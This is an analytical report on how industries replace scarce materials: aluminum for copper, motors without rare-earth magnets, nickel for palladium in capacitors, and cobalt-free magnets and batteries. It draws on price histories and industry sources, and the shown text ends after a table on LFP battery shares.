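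If users replaced 1 to 2 percent of their copper each year for ten years, consumption would end up 10 to 18 percent lower than without substitution. The price had risen to 5.7 times its starting level. These figures imply a price elasticity of demand between 0.06 and 0.12, which is low even for a short period. The calculation is crude because it ignores inflation and because some firms that decided to switch in 2010 would have finished years later. Still, it suggests that users kept copper in most of its uses through a decade of high prices, even though a cheaper conductor was available throughout.

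World copper consumption kept growing during those years, because a loss of 1 or 2 percent a year was too small to offset the growth in demand.

### Copper for data centers

Most estimates of the copper that artificial intelligence will need come from people with an interest in selling copper. A common figure of about 27 tonnes per megawatt of data center capacity comes from the Copper Development Association, an American industry group, and is based on a single Microsoft site in Chicago. Ivan Bebek, who runs the exploration company Coppernico Metals, expects data centers to account for about 3 percent of world copper demand by 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026). Bebek expects the share to be 16 to 18 percent over roughly the next ten years if the infrastructure that powers them is included.

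The world uses around 28 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so 3 percent would be about 840,000 tonnes. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, that would supply 31 gigawatts of new data centers a year. Even Bebek's lower figure therefore implies a very large build-out.

The higher figure is more doubtful. Jardim (2026), in *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*, reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that a data center uses three or four times as much base metal when the grid and power systems are included as the facility does alone. Multiplying Bebek's 3 percent by three or four gives 9 to 12 percent. The two estimates cover different periods, and base metals include aluminum as well as copper, so they needn't agree exactly. It is also hard to say how much of a new power line to attribute to a data center when homes and factories use it too.

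Both estimates place most of the metal outside the data center. *Grid investment emerging as biggest driver of future copper demand, says analyst* (Webb, 2026) reports that Charles Cooper, Wood Mackenzie's head of copper research, likewise expects electricity grids to become the most important source of growth in copper demand. This favors substitution, because aluminum has worked longest in power lines.

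Aluminum supply should not be an obstacle on this scale. Replacing all 840,000 tonnes of copper would take about 420,000 tonnes of aluminum, less than 1 percent of annual world output. Smelting uses around 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so producing the extra metal over a year would take an average of 0.7 gigawatts of electricity. The data centers would need more than forty times as much if they ran at full power.

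### Why the November price fall changes little

Copper approached $15,000 a tonne in London in late January 2026. New York prices set a record in September, but by November 18 they had fallen to $5.66 a pound (about $12,480 a tonne) after dropping 5.4 percent in a day. Six days later the London price was $11,826. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes the fall to a sell-off in technology stocks, expectations of new American tariffs, and weak Chinese demand. Doubts about how much copper AI infrastructure would need also contributed. London copper lost 14.55 percent over November, its worst month since 2011, according to 东方财富网's *LME期铜11月份累跌14.55% 创2011年以来最差单月表现* (2026).

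For anyone choosing between the metals, copper's price relative to aluminum's matters more than copper's price alone, and aluminum fell too. On November 3, copper closed at $14,034.50 and aluminum at $3,040.50 (张, 2026, *【环球财经】伦敦金属交易所基本金属3日全线下跌*), a ratio of 4.6. By the end of the month the ratio was 4.3, which Reuters had reported as the record in January. Even after the crash, then, copper was about as expensive relative to aluminum as at the start of the year. At aluminum's December 2 price, copper would have to fall to about $10,000 for the ratio to reach 3.5.

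The crash may still delay some changes, because it is harder to judge whether the gap will last when the market has lost a seventh of its value in a month. Bebek argues that low prices will also discourage investment in new mines and deepen a later shortage. Coppernico would benefit from such investment, but the argument is reasonable because mines take so long to develop.

### Announcements and tonnage in 2026

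Carmakers have made the most visible announcements. Tesla started using aluminum wiring in its Model Y in 2019. Ferrari introduced it in 2025 in its 296 model, where aluminum and thinner cables together cut the wiring's weight by 15 to 20 percent. BMW first tried aluminum conductors in 2011 and now uses many of them in its latest electric cars. The consultancy Caresoft, which takes cars apart to study them, has found aluminum wiring in new models from the Chinese companies AVATR, XPeng and Xiaomi. Volkswagen, however, told Reuters it had no concrete plans for a broad switch.

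Replacing copper matters more in electric cars, which contain 80 to 100 kilograms of it, compared with about 23 in a gasoline car, according to International Copper Association figures cited in 孙 (2026), *法拉利、宝马相继入局！汽车行业掀起“铝代铜”热潮*. In the same article, Sun Xiaoguang, an executive at the connector maker TE Connectivity, explains why the change took so long. The industry began looking for aluminum solutions about twenty years ago, but the metal crept, broke, and corroded where it met copper, and seals and crimped joints did not solve these problems. New production lines were also expensive, and the makers of wire, machinery, and connectors did not work together.

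TE sells aluminum connectors, including the COPALUM connector for old houses, so Sun has an interest in presenting the old problems as solved. But Sun's warning about cheap imitations fits the history of house wiring. A supplier could take ordinary outdoor aluminum wire, cover the joints with plastic tubing and glue, and pass a short test. The faults would appear after the cars were on the road, at so many points in the wiring that Sun thinks owners might have to scrap the car.

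In March 2025 the Chinese government issued a plan to save copper by using aluminum in building cables, solar and wind installations, motor windings and heat exchangers. China consumes more than half the world's copper and imports most of its ore. Sun says aluminum could fill a Chinese copper gap of several hundred thousand tonnes a year, but this is a supplier's claim about what is possible.

In the most prominent worldwide forecast, JPMorgan expects aluminum to displace about 2 percent of copper demand in 2026 and up to 6 percent by 2030, according to 财联社's *全球以铝代铜变革显著加速* (2026). Two percent is about 560,000 tonnes. Cars alone could hardly account for that, because each of the roughly 20 million plug-in cars sold in a year would have to contain 28 kilograms less copper. The forecast is more plausible if it also covers cables and air conditioning. If JPMorgan and Bebek are both right, aluminum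 could in 2030 replace up to twice as much copper as data centers themselves use, though their power supply will also need copper.

Company figures show aluminum replacing copper more slowly than the announcements suggest. Prysmian, the world's largest cable maker, uses about 40 percent aluminum and 60 percent copper by weight, and aluminum's share has risen by 3 percentage points in five years. Because a tonne of aluminum conducts as much as two tonnes of copper, aluminum probably provides about 57 percent of the conducting capacity in Prysmian's cables. The shift reduced the copper needed per unit of capacity by about 7 percent over the five years, or 1.4 percent a year. If cable sales grew faster than that, Prysmian's total use of copper still rose.

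Wuxi Zhongfu, a smaller supplier that makes parts for Chinese electric cars, has moved faster. Its aluminum wire products rose from about 20 percent of revenue in 2023 to about 30 percent in 2026. Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, reports steady growth in sales of aluminum tubing for heating and air conditioning, but it profits from that trend. None of these numbers measures how much copper users have replaced, and a firm's revenue can also change because of prices or new customers.

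### Which uses can change within months

Aluminum can replace copper fastest where the buyer can simply order a different cable. This is true of overhead lines, many underground cables and the main supply cables of large buildings, if there is room for the thicker conductor. Cable makers already sell both versions, codes allow both, and electricians have suitable connectors, so a data center developer who has not yet ordered a site's cables could switch without waiting for any research. Prysmian's slow shift shows that many customers still choose copper, though some of its remaining copper goes into demanding uses for which aluminum is poorly suited.

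Manufacturers have to redesign cars and air conditioners to use aluminum, and they usually make such changes when they bring out a new model. BMW took about fourteen years to go from its first aluminum conductors to using them widely, and other carmakers did not immediately follow Tesla's early start in 2019. The next carmaker should need less time because proven connectors are now available. Small transformers with aluminum windings are common, but they are bulkier than copper ones, so a utility may have to change the enclosure too. For small household circuits, builders and insurers would have to trust aluminum again, and better alloys have not restored that trust in fifty years.

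Manufacturers still use copper rather than aluminum in compact motors, most large power transformers, circuit boards, the wiring inside chips and much of the equipment in a server rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI processors announced in 2024, contains more than 5,000 copper data cables in a very small space. Optical fiber is more likely than aluminum to replace these cables, but it needs extra components that use power to convert electrical signals into light and back.

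## How far have electric motors got without rare earths?

Carmakers have sold electric cars without rare-earth magnets since 2008. Renault and BMW now build them in large numbers, and in 2026 Tesla put a new motor without rare earths into a production car. But 90 percent of electric cars still have motors with magnets, according to Renault's article *All about electric motors with no rare earths* (Chevillot, 2025). Nearly all of those magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Carmakers prefer them because the alternatives take up more space or waste more power, which is much the same reason that they prefer copper in compact motors.

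The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and most are fairly common. Neodymium is about two thirds as abundant as copper (Dow, 2026, *Tesla's new rare-earth-free EV motor is a big deal*). Rich deposits are unusual, however, and refining is concentrated in China. The country refines 92 percent of the world's neodymium and praseodymium, which magnet makers use together, and 98 to 99 percent of the dysprosium and terbium (蒋, 2026, *特斯拉无稀土电机落地*).

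### What neodymium magnets do

A car's electric motor has a fixed outer part, the stator, and a spinning inner part, the rotor. Current in the stator's copper coils creates a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor follows because it has its own magnetic field. Motor types differ mainly in where the rotor gets that field, as Nedelea explains in *Every EV Motor Type Explained*. Permanent magnets supply it without using power.

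The turning force, or torque, is roughly

torque = k × B × A × V

where B is the strength of the rotor's field in the gap between rotor and stator, A the current around the stator for each centimeter of its inner edge, V the volume of the rotor, and k a constant. A stronger magnet therefore allows a smaller motor.

Engineers compare magnets by their energy product, the most magnetic energy a magnet can supply per unit of volume. For an ideal magnet it equals B_r²/(4μ₀), where B_r is the field the magnet keeps after magnetization and μ₀ is a physical constant. A typical neodymium magnet has a B_r of 1.3 tesla, which gives about 340 kilojoules per cubic meter. Ferrite, a cheap ceramic made mostly of iron oxide, has a B_r of about 0.42 tesla, a third as strong, which gives 35 kilojoules per cubic meter, a tenth as much. Replacing the neodymium magnets in a motor with ferrite, and changing nothing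 else, would cut the torque from the magnets by about two thirds.

Neodymium magnets become easy to demagnetize above about 100°C, and a motor under heavy load gets hotter than that. Makers therefore add a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Before 2010, magnets for temperatures up to 150°C contained 2 to 6 percent heavy rare earths by weight (Smith 2018, *Three Essays on Substitution in Clean Energy Applications*). Ferrite magnets, by contrast, can lose their magnetization in severe cold.

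### The alternatives at the end of 2026

The smallest change is to keep neodymium magnets but use less dysprosium. In grain boundary diffusion, the process that saved much dysprosium after 2010, makers coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it. The metal seeps in along the boundaries between the magnet's microscopic grains, where demagnetization starts. The process needs expensive equipment and more labor, but it is now used in mass production. In 2016 Honda began selling a hybrid car whose motor magnets contained neodymium but no heavy rare earths.

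To make up for ferrite's weak magnetism, designers put more magnet material in the rotor, arrange it so that several magnets feed each pole, and shape the surrounding steel to add torque. This usually makes the motor larger and heavier. General Motors' mass-produced 2016 Chevrolet Volt used ferrite in one of its two motors. Ferrite has also improved since then. Radial Magnets, a supplier, recommends reconsidering grades that contain lanthanum and cobalt, although they remain far weaker than neodymium magnets. (Lanthanum is itself a rare earth, but a cheap and plentiful one.) *Hennes forskning kan innebära slutet för sällsynta jordartsmetaller* (Evertiq, December 2026) reported that Danyang Cui, a researcher at University West in Sweden, had designed ferrite motors that perform comparably to today's motors. A prototype confirmed the computer simulations, but it needs further development before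 it can be used in a car.

Induction motors have no permanent magnets. The stator's field induces currents in metal bars in the rotor, and those currents create the rotor's field. This only works if the rotor turns slightly slower than the stator's field. The percentage difference in speed, called slip, equals the percentage of the power reaching the rotor that turns into heat there. Tesla used an induction motor in its first car, the 2008 Roadster, and motors of this type are still mass-produced. Because they are less efficient than permanent-magnet motors, carmakers now mostly use them as a second motor that runs only when the car needs extra power or grip.

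A small loss of efficiency matters because batteries are expensive. If a motor without magnets uses 3 percent more energy, a car with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery needs another 2.25 kilowatt-hours to keep its range. At around $100 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $225. A motor with 1.5 kilograms of neodymium magnets contains about 0.45 kilograms of rare earths, which would cost about $45 at $100 a kilogram. The price of rare earths would have to rise fivefold before the less efficient motor saved money, unless it was also much cheaper to build.

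Wound-rotor motors use an electromagnet instead of permanent magnets. Current flows through copper coils in the rotor, usually supplied through sliding contacts called brushes. The coils heat up, the contacts wear, and the motor is slightly bigger. But the car can reduce the rotor current when it doesn't need a strong field, which saves energy at highway speeds. Renault has mass-produced cars with these motors since 2012, and BMW since 2020. Cars can therefore sell well without permanent magnets in their motors, but these motors use more copper.

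In a reluctance motor, the rotor is just steel with shaped gaps. It turns because the magnetic field pulls the steel towards the position where the field can pass through it most easily. The rotor is cheap and stays cool, but the motor gives less torque for its size, tends to be noisier, and needs larger power electronics. Factories already use reluctance motors to drive pumps and fans, but no major carmaker relies on one alone in a mass-market car. Most motors with magnets, including ferrite motors, get part of their torque from the same effect.

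Iron nitride comes closest to a drop-in substitute. Its theoretical magnetization is higher than that of neodymium magnets, and both of its ingredients are abundant. But an opposing magnetic field demagnetizes it more easily, and it breaks down at a little over 200°C, so makers can't fuse the powder in a furnace as they do with neodymium magnets. Honda invested in Niron Magnetics, the main company developing iron nitride magnets, in September 2026 (Leggett, 2026, *Honda invests in US-based rare-earth-free magnet company*). The magnets are not yet in mass production for car motors. Any new magnet, including those that researchers now design with AI, would also have to pass carmakers' tests.

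### The price shock of 2010 and 2011

Manufacturers began to worry about neodymium magnets when rare-earth prices rose sharply. These monthly averages for dysprosium oxide come from *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* (2025), which presents data from the consultancy Adamas Intelligence.

| Date | Price per kilogram | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
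| January 2009 | $91 | China had been cutting its export quotas for several years |
| January 2010 | $129 | China raised export duties and cut its quota again |
| January 2011 | $343 | Buyers expected another quota cut of 35 percent |
| May 2011 | $799 | |
| June 2011 | $1,440 | China cracked down on illegal mining |
| August 2011 | $2,377 | Peak |
| December 2012 | $748 | |
| 2016 | about $180 | Lowest point |

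The price of dysprosium had already more than doubled in 2010 when exports to Japan stopped that September, and it rose only modestly over the next few months, although many accounts blame the halt for the price rise. Hoarding made the later rise worse. Sprecher and colleagues found that Japanese carmakers began stockpiling dysprosium at the height of the crisis. Customers of Santoku, a large trader, wanted it to hold two years of supply, so it had to buy an extra year's worth at the highest prices.

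Large wind turbines often contain more than a ton of neodymium magnets. Smith and the economist Eggert asked 22 experts, 17 of them from the magnet and motor industries, how much the makers of magnets and wind turbines had used each of eight responses between 2010 and 2016.

| Response | Example | How much it happened |
|---|---|---|
| New process | Grain boundary diffusion | At least moderately |
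| Passing on the cost | Higher magnet prices | Moderately |
| Different grade | A magnet with less heat resistance, in a cooler generator | Moderately |
| Different system | A generator without magnets | Moderately |
| Less waste | Thinner saw blades | Somewhat to moderately |
| Different element | Terbium in place of dysprosium | Somewhat |
| Absorbing the cost | Lower profit for the magnet maker | Somewhat |
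| Different magnet | Ferrite in place of neodymium | Somewhat at most |

Magnet makers first passed the cost of dysprosium on to their customers, because this required no change to the factory. Dysprosium sometimes accounted for 95 percent of the cost of a magnet, and one expert estimated that the price of some magnets rose by more than 600 percent. Customers soon objected. Magnet makers then turned to grain boundary diffusion, which the Japanese company Sumitomo had developed in 2002, and one expert believed that more than three quarters of the industry eventually adopted it. A similar process let a large Chinese manufacturer remove dysprosium from half its products.

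Wind turbine makers already had generators without magnets. General Electric went back to them for its onshore turbines in 2012, partly because of magnet costs. Siemens developed a way to cool its generators so that their magnets needed less dysprosium. Replacing neodymium magnets with another kind would have taken years of testing, and prices fell before anyone had a strong reason to start.

These ratings are opinions from a small, non-random group and apply mainly to wind power. Sprecher and colleagues found that several makers of audio and factory equipment replaced nearly all their neodymium magnets with rare-earth-free types in about two years. Loudspeakers have room for the bigger magnets these types require. One large supplier said about 10 percent of its customers switched to samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate heat well, and about 20 percent chose weaker grades of neodymium magnet.

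### Substitution, new mines or weaker demand?

Sprecher and colleagues estimate that substitution closed the gap about two and a half times as fast as mines outside China did, which would make it responsible for about 70 percent of the relief. By their figures, Chinese output fell from 130,000 tons in 2010 to 95,000 in 2014, while output elsewhere rose from 3,500 to 16,000, replacing a little over a third of the lost Chinese output. Most of the early increase came from mines that already produced other metals, because a new rare-earth mine takes 4 to 13 years to open. These mines yielded mostly light rare earths, so they did little to relieve the dysprosium shortage.

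Total recorded output fell by 17 percent, yet prices collapsed. By the end of 2015 rare-earth oxides cost 93 percent less than at their peak, according to a filing by the exploration company Rare Element Resources. Users must have needed much less than before or got material from unrecorded Chinese mines. Both probably happened, but nobody has good figures for illegal mining.

Weaker demand also mattered. The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2013) estimates that American consumption of imported rare earths fell by 27 percent in 2012, and attributes this to both a sluggish economy and more efficient use of materials. It doesn't separate the two effects, and the figure includes many uses besides magnets. The price of neodymium oxide fell from $195 to $80 a kilogram that year, while the new processing plant at the large American mine at Mountain Pass, California, was still unfinished. Dysprosium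 had lost almost a third of its value by February 2012.

The timing suggests that prices first fell because buyers stopped hoarding and ordered less, and that substitution and new mines then kept them down. For dysprosium, using less of it in magnets was probably the most important lasting change. The evidence is too thin to say exactly how much each cause contributed. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, also conclude that such adjustments limited the cost to Japan. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that the restrictions prompted innovation in industries abroad.

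Companies announced at least seven factories for recycling neodymium magnets between 2011 and 2013, but they supplied only a negligible amount of recycled material.

### How the price collapse stopped redesign

Magnet makers kept using less dysprosium after it became cheap, because they had already bought the equipment and learned the process. Manufacturers who had planned to remove the magnets mostly changed their minds. Experts told Smith and Eggert that turbine makers went back to magnet generators as prices fell. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toyota hybrid motors avoid rare earth metals*, an archive story rewritten for publication, that in January 2012 Toyota was at an advanced stage of developing an induction motor for its hybrids. Toyota later used a small induction motor for the rear wheels of some Prius cars, but it kept magnets in the main motor.

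Suppose a car motor contains 60 grams of dysprosium, and a redesign to remove it would cost $20 million. At the peak price, the dysprosium cost about $143 per car, so a company building 100,000 cars a year would have recovered that cost in 17 months. At the 2016 price, the dysprosium cost about $11 per car, and recovery would have taken more than 18 years. A company that expected the price to fall therefore had good reason not to start the redesign.

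Adamas reports that the share of electric cars sold with rare-earth-free motors rose from less than 1 percent in 2010 to more than 12 percent by late 2017, then fell to about 3 percent as prices stayed low. It attributes the rise to a delayed reaction to the price shock. But Tesla, which had chosen induction motors before the shock, accounts for most of the 12 percent, since it sold about 100,000 of the roughly 1.2 million plug-in cars sold worldwide in 2017. The share then dropped when Tesla put magnets in the motors of the Model 3, its first mass-market car, to make it more efficient. Fear of another shortage may have influenced other companies, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

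Low prices also hurt the new mines. Molycorp, which owned Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. Both kinds of relief thus depended on high prices, which they helped to bring down.

Smith also asked experts in 2016 what would happen if heavy rare earths became expensive again and stayed that way. Over five years, they expected the amount in a typical turbine magnet to fall by 18 percent through ordinary progress and by 43 percent if the price doubled. The difference implies a price elasticity of demand of about 0.5. But they expected even an extreme price increase to cut the amount by only 55 percent. After the easy savings, makers would have to change the generator itself to cut further.

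### China's export controls of 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring a license for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and of magnets containing them. Adamas expected approval to take 45 business days or more. By late May, Suzuki had stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and Ford had closed a plant in Chicago for a week. Elon Musk said the controls also delayed production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. These factories could have paid more for magnets but couldn't get enough of them.

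The choice of metals in China's April controls affected which substitutes could help. Manufacturers had turned to samarium-cobalt magnets after 2010, but exporting these now required a license too. Neodymium was not controlled, so neodymium magnets without dysprosium or terbium needed no license. A carmaker that removed the last few percent of heavy rare earths from its magnets was therefore as well protected from the controls as one that removed the magnets.

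In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which it suspended in November after Presidents Xi and Trump met. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licenses remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. By December 2025 China had begun to give some exporters general licenses, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (US Geological Survey, 2026). This eases the shortage but leaves buyers dependent on Chinese officials.

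This time prices rose mainly outside China. Johnston puts the average price of dysprosium oxide at $239 a kilogram in 2025, down from $257 in 2024. In late May 2026 a kilogram cost 1,230 yuan in China, roughly $175, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026). The gap is widest for yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engine coatings. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America in November 2026 and $9 in China.

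Chinese factories build most of the world's electric cars, so most of the industry has not faced a shortage. Neodymium did become more expensive in China, and supply was still tight in July 2026, but that month the largest Chinese suppliers cut their price for rare-earth concentrate for the first time in eight quarters, as Li (2026) reported in *China rare-earth price dip ends seven-quarter rally*.

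Governments have tried to protect new mines from another collapse in prices. The US Defense Department guarantees MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The guarantee helps secure the supply of magnets, but it does nothing for a company developing a motor without them. If the new mines succeed and prices fall, that company's customers could lose interest, as turbine makers did after 2012.

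### Promised and actual production dates

In March 2023 Tesla announced that its next permanent-magnet motor would contain no rare earths. It presented the motor in its Cybercab taxi in September 2026. This took three and a half years, even though Tesla designs its own motors and had already built several types. Tesla began before the 2025 controls and gave lower cost as a main reason, so the time it took doesn't show how quickly a carmaker can react to an emergency.

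蒋 reports that American certification documents list a single permanent-magnet motor of 163 kilowatts, enough to drive an ordinary passenger car. A Tesla investor wrote that it is 18 percent smaller and 25 percent lighter than other top-performing motors. Musk confirmed this and said the car's range had not suffered. Tesla hasn't published the full specifications or said what the magnets are made of, though ferrite is the most likely material. If the figures hold in a comparison with a modern neodymium motor of equal power, Tesla has avoided the usual increase in size by redesigning the motor. Jia Shuo, an industry analyst, attributes this to combined changes in the rotor, windings, cooling and manufacturing. The same design may not suit every model, because a taxi doesn't need the acceleration or top speed of a sports car.

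BMW and Renault were already selling cars with wound-rotor motors when the controls began, and suppliers such as ZF are developing similar ones, according to Autohaus' *Elektromotoren ohne Magnete*. Renault has promised a more powerful version for 2027. In late 2025, though, Reuters reported that Renault had dropped its French partner, Valeo, and was considering a cheaper Chinese supplier for part of the motor. Autohaus rightly warns that a motor without magnets does not guarantee independence from China.

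Switching to motors without rare earths reduces total demand for magnets only if the switch happens faster than the market grows. CITIC Securities expects electric cars' demand for high-performance neodymium magnets to grow by 19 to 20 percent a year from 2024 to 2028, according to 北京商报's article on the Tesla motor (2026). At 20 percent, moving a tenth of all electric cars to these motors would offset about seven months of growth.

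## Which substitutions kept pace with a boom?

As with tin, an industry's use of a scarce material depends on how many units it makes, what share of them contain the material, and how much each of those contains. When output grows by 47 percent in a year, as ceramic capacitor output did in 2000, the product of the other two factors has to fall by 32 percent to keep total use level (1/1.47 is about 0.68). At 20 percent growth, the rate for electric cars in 2025, it has to fall by 17 percent. Capacitor makers came close to keeping use level when palladium became expensive. Battery makers have come close with cobalt only since 2023. Solar manufacturers fell far behind with silver until their own growth slowed.

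### Nickel electrodes and the furnace problem

A ceramic capacitor stores electric charge between layers of metal, called electrodes, separated by thin layers of insulating ceramic. A smartphone can contain more than a thousand of these capacitors. Manufacturers stack the layers and fire them together at about 1,350°C. Most metals would oxidize at that temperature in ordinary air and stop conducting, according to the NASA report *Ni-BaTiO3-Based Base-Metal Electrode (BME) Ceramic Capacitors for Space Applications*. Makers therefore used platinum, palladium, or an alloy of silver and palladium.

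Nickel was the obvious cheap alternative to palladium. John Herbert invented a capacitor with nickel electrodes in England in the 1950s, according to *Electrode Materials for Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* (1992), published in the manufacturer KEMET's newsletter, Tech Topics. In 1992, a pound of palladium cost $1,500 and a pound of nickel $3.40.

Nickel survives the firing of a ceramic capacitor only if the furnace contains very little oxygen, but those conditions damage the ceramic. The usual ceramic, barium titanate, is an oxide and loses some of its oxygen atoms when fired this way. Each lost atom leaves behind electrons that are free to move, so the ceramic starts to conduct and the capacitor leaks charge. Manufacturers could not use nickel until they had a ceramic that still insulated after firing in so little oxygen.

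The Japanese company Murata began looking for a way to make ceramic capacitors with nickel electrodes in 1974, after the prices of silver and palladium had risen steeply. In 1975 it found that barium titanate kept its insulation if calcium oxide replaced some of the barium oxide. (Some of the calcium atoms take the place of titanium atoms and capture the loose electrons.) Murata then spent seven more years making the layers thinner, stacking more of them and improving reliability. An American firm, Centralab, started selling nickel capacitors in 1979, but their insulation deteriorated and it had to stop production. Murata began mass production in 1982, when nickel cost about a three-hundredth as much as the silver-palladium alloy. This account comes from the IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Commercialization of Multi-Layer Ceramic Capacitors with Nickel electrode (Ni-MLCCs), 1982*, a proposal for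 a historical plaque that Murata paid for, so it may overstate Murata's lead.

An industry analyst writing for TTI Europe (2017) dates mass production to 1993 instead, and says that nickel had entered every part of the market by 1998. Murata's early capacitors probably had only a few uses. Either way, nickel spread slowly at first. Palladium traded at around $100 an ounce in the early 1990s, so manufacturers had little reason to rebuild their production lines.

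### The palladium price peak

Most of the world's palladium came from Russia. *Unobtanium the rise fall and future of palladium*, from the London precious-metals trade association LBMA, recounts that in October 1996 President Yeltsin abolished the agency that had issued temporary export permits. Shipments stopped for several months, the price rose from $120 to $200 an ounce, and similar delays followed almost every year.

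The table shows how capacitor makers responded.

| Year | Average palladium price per ounce | Share of capacitors without palladium | Capacitor output (1998 = 100) | Capacitors with palladium (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $290 | about 25% | 100 | 75 |
| 1999 | $363 | 38% | 118 | 73 |
| 2000 | $692 | 54% | 173 | 80 |

The output figures for 1998 and 1999 and the 1998 share come from Hilliard's *Platinum-Group Metals*, a yearly review for the US Geological Survey. The later shares and the growth in 2000 come from Hilliard's review of the following year, and the prices come from a 2003 summary by Hilliard. The 1998 share counts only nickel and other base metals, while the later shares may include some silver.

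In two years, capacitor output rose by 73 percent, while the number of capacitors containing palladium rose by about 6 percent. Nearly all the growth was in capacitors made with substitutes. The electronics industry used 64,400 kilograms of palladium in 2000, still 5 percent more than in 1999. If its palladium use had grown as fast as capacitor output, it would have needed about 90,000 kilograms. The difference was about a tenth of the world's supply in 2000.

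Nickel capacitors were on sale long before the price of palladium rose, so the time to first commercial use was zero. Substitutes reached half of new production in 2000, less than four years after the first delay in Russian palladium shipments. The shortage doesn't seem to have limited capacitor output, since output grew fastest in the year the price rose most.

Substitution was only one reason palladium became cheap again. The London price peaked in early 2001, at $1,194 an ounce according to LBMA and $1,075 according to Hilliard, and had fallen to $326 by November. By then the technology boom had ended. Demand for palladium from the electronics industry fell by more than two thirds in 2001, which Just Auto attributes to a slump in component production and high stocks of metal. Recycling Today's *Palladium demand slumping* also mentions the spread of nickel pastes, but calls the fall in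 capacitor sales spectacular. Carmakers, who used much more palladium than electronics firms, were going back to platinum in catalytic converters and using up metal they had hoarded. Ford wrote off $952 million, mostly on palladium it had bought when the price was high.

Capacitor manufacturers didn't return to palladium when it became cheap. Hilliard reports that by 2002 they had replaced it in all but the highest-performance types. Electronics firms bought 710,000 ounces that year, according to *Platinum 2003* (2003), compared with 1.99 million in 1999, although they were still drawing on stocks. With nickel, manufacturers could also afford to stack many more layers, and the new capacitors replaced tantalum in some uses.

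Donahoe and Hillman (2003), in *Failures in Base Metal Electrode (BME) Capacitors*, reported that careful qualification tests had predicted very long lives for the nickel capacitors, but some failed after long periods without power in humidity above 85 percent. As with aluminum house wiring, the fault appeared only in conditions that the tests had not covered, but this time manufacturers kept the substitute.

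### Ferrite magnets after the cobalt scare

Companies obtain cobalt mainly as a by-product of mining copper or nickel, so its output barely responds to its own price. In the 1970s, production was also concentrated in one place. Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) produced 47 percent of the world's cobalt, nearly all of it from the mines around Kolwezi, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament.

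In May 1978, rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's Shaba region. Demand for cobalt was already high and producers had little in stock. The spot price rose from $18 to $99 a kilogram in seven months, according to *Cobalt supply security*, a US Geological Survey fact sheet.

One of cobalt's main uses was in alnico, a family of magnet alloys named after aluminum, nickel and cobalt. *Cobalt Essential to High Performance Magnetics* (Baylis and Constantinides, 2012) dates the first alnico with cobalt to 1934. Ferrite magnets, which need no cobalt, had been on sale since the 1950s. The two materials store similar amounts of magnetic energy in the same volume, but they need different shapes. Alnico produces a stronger field than ferrite but is much easier to demagnetize, so an alnico magnet has to be long, while a ferrite magnet can be short and wide.

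Loudspeaker makers therefore replaced the tall alnico plug behind the cone with a flat ferrite ring, and changed the steel around it to fit. JBL, a large American manufacturer, brought out ferrite designs around 1980, about two years after the invasion. The redesign was small, and no regulator had to approve it.

The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market* attributes a massive and lasting fall in cobalt demand to substitution. Some of the fall must have had another cause, because Shedd's *Cobalt* lists a sharp recession in 1981 and 1982 among the main influences on the price. Makers of jet engines also had few alternatives to cobalt alloys. Still, the loudspeaker makers showed that an industry can drop a metal in a couple of years when a substitute is already in mass production. But they were responding to a sudden shock, and their output wasn't growing fast enough to cancel out the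 cobalt savings.

### Batteries without cobalt

Electric cars were the harder test of cobalt substitution. Until recently, most of their batteries had a positive electrode containing lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt. The cobalt helps keep the electrode's crystal structure stable as the battery charges and discharges.

In 1997, John Goodenough's research group at the University of Texas published an alternative, lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains neither cobalt nor nickel. LFP conducts electricity poorly, but over the next few years researchers overcame this by making the particles very small and coating them with carbon. LFP batteries were powering cordless tools by 2006, and the Chinese company BYD put them in a plug-in hybrid car in 2008. They still store less energy per kilogram than batteries with nickel and cobalt, so cars that use them have a shorter range or are heavier.

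Between early 2016 and early 2018, the price of cobalt roughly quadrupled as investors and carmakers anticipated a boom in electric cars. The industry responded first with thrifting. Battery makers moved from a common electrode with equal parts nickel, manganese and cobalt toward one with eight parts nickel to one part each of the others, which cut cobalt from a third of the three metals to a tenth. LFP lost ground at first because Chinese subsidies favored cars with long range. It recovered after China reduced those subsidies in 2019 and battery makers learned to pack cells directly into the battery case without separate modules, which saved much of the extra space that LFP needed.

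The figures below are rounded, and the last column assumes that cars with LFP had batteries of average size.

| Year | Cobalt price per kilogram | Electric cars sold (millions) | LFP share of electric-car batteries | Cars with other batteries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $31 | 3 | under 20% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | $64 | 10 | about 30% | 7 |
| 2023 | $34 | 14 | over 40% | 8 |
| 2024 | $26 | 17 | nearly 50% | 8.5 |
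| 2025 | $21 in February, about $50 in December | 20 | over 55% | 9 |

The 2025 sales figure comes from the International Energy Agency's yearly report, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), and the last two market shares also come from the agency.

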